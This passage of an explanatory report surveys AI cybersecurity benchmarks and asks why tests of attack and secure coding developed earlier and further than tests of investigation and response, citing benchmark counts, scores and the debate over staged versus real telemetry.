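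Neither trial had an answer key, so nobody knows how many flaws the models missed. Neither gave a comparable human team the same time and systems without AI, so it is hard to say how much the models added. Although the title of the Coordination Centre's study mentions "cyber defence", both trials were searches for weaknesses, so they couldn't measure whether a model would notice a real intruder among ordinary users, lock that intruder out or get a service running again.

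## Why tests of attack and of code developed further

Tests of investigation and response are newer and fewer than tests of attack or secure code. No complete list of benchmarks seems to exist, but three published tables allow a rough count. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) list benchmarks for security agents in *LLM agents security duality*. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) compare recent tests of repair, including their own, in *CWE-bench*. Damie and colleagues list 15 secure-coding benchmarks.

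| Kind of benchmark | Counted from | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Xu and colleagues | 6 | 1 | not covered | 7 |
| Investigation | Xu and colleagues | 0 | 2 | not covered | 2 |
| Attack and defence together | Xu and colleagues | 0 | 2 | not covered | 2 |
| Repair | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Secure coding | Damie and colleagues | – | – | – | 15 |

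Secure-coding tests started earliest, with SecurityEval in 2022, CyberSecEval in 2023 and CodeSecEval in 2024.

The tables have large gaps. Xu and colleagues searched mainly literature from 2022 to 2025 and chose representative examples, so their tables leave out CyberGym, one of the largest tests of attack. The repair table also omits AutoPatchBench and SEC-bench. Counting benchmarks also gives CFA-Bench, which has 20 forensic cases, the same weight as NYU CTF Bench, which has 200 puzzles.

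Apart from quizzes, benchmarks for defensive operations came about two years after those for attack. At least ten tests of investigation, threat hunting, triage or detection appeared in 2026, including SIABench, LEGION, ALERT-BENCH and CTI-REALM.

Research on security agents is similarly uneven. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) sorted papers by the stage of attack or defence they cover, counting some under several stages. They found 52 on discovering vulnerabilities and 50 on exploiting them, but only 27 on detecting attacks, 11 on threat hunting, 9 on triage and 6 on response. However, some stages of attack also had few papers, with only two on persistence and three on exfiltration, so a good explanation has to account for those gaps too.

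### Exploits that prove themselves

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call success at attack "self-certifying", because a captured flag or a crash proves that the attack worked. Success at defence has no equivalent proof. In their example, a file server has a flaw that lets visitors read files outside the shared folder. An attacker needs only one vulnerable part of the program, while a defender has to fix every one and keep downloads working.

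Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, argues more broadly that AI improves fastest where a cheap automated test can check its work thousands of times, and that attack has such a test but defence mostly doesn't. Montenegro is an analyst at an advisory firm that works with technology companies, and the article is opinion rather than research.

The survey by Shahriar and colleagues gives this idea some support. They conclude that research clusters in the stages of an attack that give immediate feedback. This would also explain the neglect of persistence, since an intruder can't quickly confirm that they will stay hidden for a month. But they suggest other reasons for that gap, including ethical concerns about building malware.

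The best counterexample is CWE-bench itself, which grades a defensive task automatically. It has 250 tasks, each built by inserting new vulnerabilities into a real open-source project. The agent reads a description of the system and the threats it faces, but doesn't learn what the flaws are, where they are or how many there are. Its score is

*R* = *S* × *F*

where *S* is 1 if the repaired program blocks the prepared exploits and *F* is 1 if the program's original functions still work. If either is 0, the attempt fails. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of 11 agents, with 67% of its attempts succeeding. It solved 79% of the tasks at least once in four attempts.

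This check is easy to run, but building it took a lot of work. Panels of AI judges examined patches, and the researchers reviewed cases where the judges disagreed with the tests. They then added tests to catch incomplete repairs and replaced tests that accepted only one way of fixing a flaw. Most of CyberGym's construction, by contrast, could be automated because each crashing input already existed.

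Investigations can also be checked automatically. ExCyTIn-Bench does this with fixed-format answers, although its questions reveal that there was an attack. Ease of checking is probably the best single explanation for why attack tests are further developed, as long as the effort of building the check is counted.

### Public puzzles and private logs

Much of the material for attack and coding benchmarks was available for free. Competitions publish their puzzles, the CVE Program publishes records of flaws, and OSS-Fuzz keeps inputs that crash programs. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) notes that researchers have mined open-source projects for functional and security tests.

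Companies have good reasons not to publish their logs, which can reveal what their staff do and where their defences are weak. CrowdStrike claims to observe trillions of events a day across its customers' systems, and points out that AI laboratories don't have comparable data.

Yet a lack of data can't be the whole reason that tests of investigation came later. Boss of the SOC's logs, questions and answers have been public since 2017, years before the first of these benchmarks for language models. *DefenderBench* (2025) relies entirely on public datasets and environments for its five security tasks.

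Researchers can also stage an attack and record it, as they did for ExCyTIn-Bench and CTI-REALM. They know what the attacker did, so the telemetry comes with known answers.

But staged data can make a task unrealistically easy. In ALERT-BENCH, two detection rules produced nearly all the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. The secrecy of real logs probably better explains why defensive tests are unrealistic than why they arrived late.

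### Paying to measure dangerous skills

AI companies and governments want to know whether each major new model could help criminals break into computers, so there is steady demand for tests of attack. The British government has tested more than 30 leading systems, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026).

Google DeepMind's framework shows how much work a company may put into such a test. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They used these and other attack records to choose seven typical attack chains. An attack chain is the sequence of stages from studying the target to stealing data or causing damage.

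For each chain, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that have traditionally required the most time, effort or expertise from attackers. Finding an unknown flaw, for example, can take experts months. If AI greatly reduced that work, many more people could carry out the whole attack. The researchers compare their method to measuring inflation, where economists track the price of a fixed basket of goods. They then worked with outside organisations to write 50 new challenges covering different stages.

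An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50. That result is far out of date, but the researchers' criticism of other tests is still useful. They found that evaluators paid much more attention to exploiting vulnerabilities than to avoiding detection and keeping access. Demand from companies and governments evidently hadn't been enough to fill those gaps.

Large organisations have paid for defensive tests too. Microsoft researchers built CTI-REALM, and Meta and CrowdStrike built CyberSOCEval. DARPA started its competition for automated repair in 2023. Attack benchmarks don't always need a laboratory's budget. University researchers, for example, built NYU CTF Bench from a student competition.

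There don't seem to be any published figures comparing spending on the two kinds of test. Demand for safety testing probably helps explain why AISI's attack ranges became so elaborate, but it is a weaker explanation for the first attack benchmarks, which mostly reused existing puzzles.

### A head start from coding tests

Secure-coding researchers could build on an existing method. Chen and colleagues introduced the HumanEval coding benchmark and the pass@k metric in 2021. According to *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, CWEval and CodeGuard+ adapted that metric to security.

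Larger coding tests gave security researchers material as well as metrics. *AuraForge* (2026) lists SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks in which agents resolve issues in Python projects. A researcher who starts from such a collection already has working projects and functional tests. Attack tests also benefited, since InterCode-CTF grew out of InterCode, a benchmark for interactive coding.

However, this head start didn't quickly produce good tests of security. HumanEval already marked programs by running them in 2021, but most of the secure-coding benchmarks on Damie and colleagues' list still used only static analysers. Patir and colleagues also found that few benchmarks run attacks against code that has passed functional tests.

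Existing coding tests made it easy to start a secure-coding benchmark, but they didn't include attacks, which are the hardest part to create. Damie and colleagues point out that people can't write test cases by hand on a large scale. AutoBaxBuilder is meant to solve this by having language models create new web-application tasks together with functional tests and exploits.

### One company's systems and an opponent who reacts

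The correct defensive decision often depends on facts specific to the organisation, and experienced analysts can disagree about how to label an alert. CrowdStrike argues that a bank and a hospital face different threats, so they need different tests.

Xu and colleagues describe some evidence that local knowledge matters. A system called LocalIntel writes threat reports for a particular organisation by combining public information with the organisation's own records. Without those records, the relevance of its reports fell by 27%.

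Mistakes in defence can also disrupt a business, since disconnecting a computer or a network can interrupt people's work. Shahriar and colleagues found that 39 of the 47 attack systems they classified could work from start to finish with little or no human approval, compared with only 5 of the 35 defensive systems. They attribute the difference largely to caution about such disruption. A realistic test of most defensive systems would therefore have to include an analyst, which would make it slower and harder to repeat.

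Tests of defense are also harder to interpret when the opponent reacts, because a machine that nobody breaks into may have had a good defender or just a weak attacker. Balassone and colleagues recommend running contests on machines with a complete list of known flaws, so that researchers can see which flaws the defender missed.

Attacks also depend on the organisation, but researchers have tested them by leaving out much of that complexity. Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues found in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* that many attack benchmarks use CTF-style puzzles or a single machine. They cite a 2016 estimate that real attackers spend about 80% of their time moving between machines.

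*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) makes a similar criticism and tests agents on a live network of about 8,000 machines. The paper reports that an agent system called ARTEMIS finished ahead of nine of the ten human professionals. The target was complicated, but the testers could still confirm each break-in.

Defensive researchers can simplify in the same way, as Boss of the SOC does with a fictional company. Local context therefore doesn't explain well why investigation tests arrived late. It better explains why almost no tests let a model lock accounts or restore servers, since the right action there depends on what the business can't do without.

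### More attack tests or more real telemetry

Researchers disagree about which tests to build next. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that better tests of attack would help defenders.

The argument is that defenders need AI agents as capable as the attackers' so that they can find weaknesses first. Building a tailored attack used to take scarce experts a long time, so most organisations weren't worth attacking. AI agents could attempt thousands of such attacks cheaply, and an attacker could profit even if nearly all of them failed. Safeguards on commercial models won't stop someone who runs an open model and removes its restrictions.

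The paper calls for benchmarks that cover a complete attack. It proposes keeping the attacking agents inside audited cyber ranges and using what they find to produce patches, regression tests and separate agents that can only defend. It also considers whether criminals will find AI agents too unreliable, or whether AI progress will stall. It argues that even partial automation could change the economics of attack, and that counting on a stall would be risky.

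One strong reply is that finding flaws may no longer be what holds defenders back. Montenegro cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which partners used Claude Mythos to search widely used software. Within a month they reported more than 10,000 serious flaws, but by then developers had patched only 75 of 530 reported issues. More capable attack agents could add to the backlog of unpatched flaws. CrowdStrike also points out that most breaches don't start with an exploit.

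The position paper partly addresses both points. It proposes using attack agents to help write patches and having ranges record everything the agents do. Recordings of attacks that use stolen passwords could become defensive tests with known answers. But the paper's table of 11 existing benchmarks includes none on SOC work, and its proposals for new benchmarks concentrate on attack.

CrowdStrike wants evaluators to start from the work security teams do, such as triage, investigation and hunting. It argues that tests should use real telemetry and suit a particular customer, because invented scenarios may not resemble real intrusions. It also criticises public benchmarks for saturation and contamination. CrowdStrike's products draw on its private telemetry, and its essay presents the company as well placed to define how to measure AI. Buyers should allow for this commercial interest, although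 ALERT-BENCH's unrealistic mix of alerts independently supports part of its argument.

The best reply to CrowdStrike is that real telemetry isn't reliably labeled. If nobody noticed an intrusion, its records would be labeled harmless, and a model that detected it would be marked wrong. Researchers who stage an attack avoid this problem because they know what happened. Outsiders also can't check a private test, and scores from tests tailored to different customers can't be compared.

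A possible compromise is to publish only some of a benchmark's tasks, as CWE-bench did when it released 100 and kept 150 private. The 11 agents ranked similarly on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.82, and their scores differed by 2.7 percentage points on average. A defensive benchmark could do the same with recordings of staged attacks, and a company with real telemetry could check whether the rankings hold on its own systems. This would let outsiders check part of the result, though it wouldn't tell a hospital how a model will handle its particular alerts.

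### Tests that become training

Developers can also train models on tasks that have an automatic check. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* recommends cyber ranges for this purpose, because an exploit either works or doesn't. If more such tasks exist for attack than for defence, models may become better at attack.

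Researchers already train models on such tasks. Shahriar and colleagues describe CTF Dojo, a set of hacking puzzles in containers, and report that training on it improved benchmark results. *KaliBench* (2026) offers automatic rewards for using security tools. For secure coding, *SecureVibe* (2026) uses two sets of benchmark tasks for training and keeps BaxBench and another benchmark for testing.

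But training a model to pass a check doesn't guarantee that it learns the skill the check is meant to measure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) trained two Gemma 4 models with a reward for code that passed functional tests and triggered no static analyser warnings. It then compared each trained model with the original, using the best of four answers from each.

| Measure | Gemma 4 31B, original | Gemma 4 31B, trained | Gemma 4 26B, original | Gemma 4 26B, trained |
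|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a security warning | 35.6% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Working and secure on CWEval | 55.4% | 56.2% | 50.4% | 53.2% |
| Working and secure on BaxBench | 40.1% | 38.2% | 37.1% | 38.5% |

The trained models' code raised fewer warnings from analysers, but it was not clearly more resistant to attacks, as none of the differences on CWEval or BaxBench was statistically significant.

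Security training can even make a model's results worse. Patir and colleagues tested PurpCodeRL, a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained with security-focused reinforcement learning. It wrote working, secure code for 30.3% of CWEval tasks, compared with 41.2% for the original model, though it scored slightly higher on BaxBench, at 4.6% compared with 3.8%. Part of the problem may be that such training can conflate refusing dangerous requests with writing safe code.

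It is much harder to show that uneven testing has made the leading models better at attack than at defence. Scores on Cybench and CyberGym rose very quickly, which fits the idea, but general improvements in coding and reasoning could also explain the rise. In CyberArena's contests, the systems that were better at attack also tended to be better at defence, so some of the skill seems to carry over. A direct test would give copies of one model equal amounts of training on attack and on defence, then compare how much each skill improved.

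Defensive training tasks do exist. Shahriar and colleagues describe Simbian's threat-hunting benchmark as a reinforcement-learning benchmark because a program can check every timestamp an agent submits. But the answer key comes from Sigma rules, so training on the benchmark would reward a model only for finding what those rules already catch.
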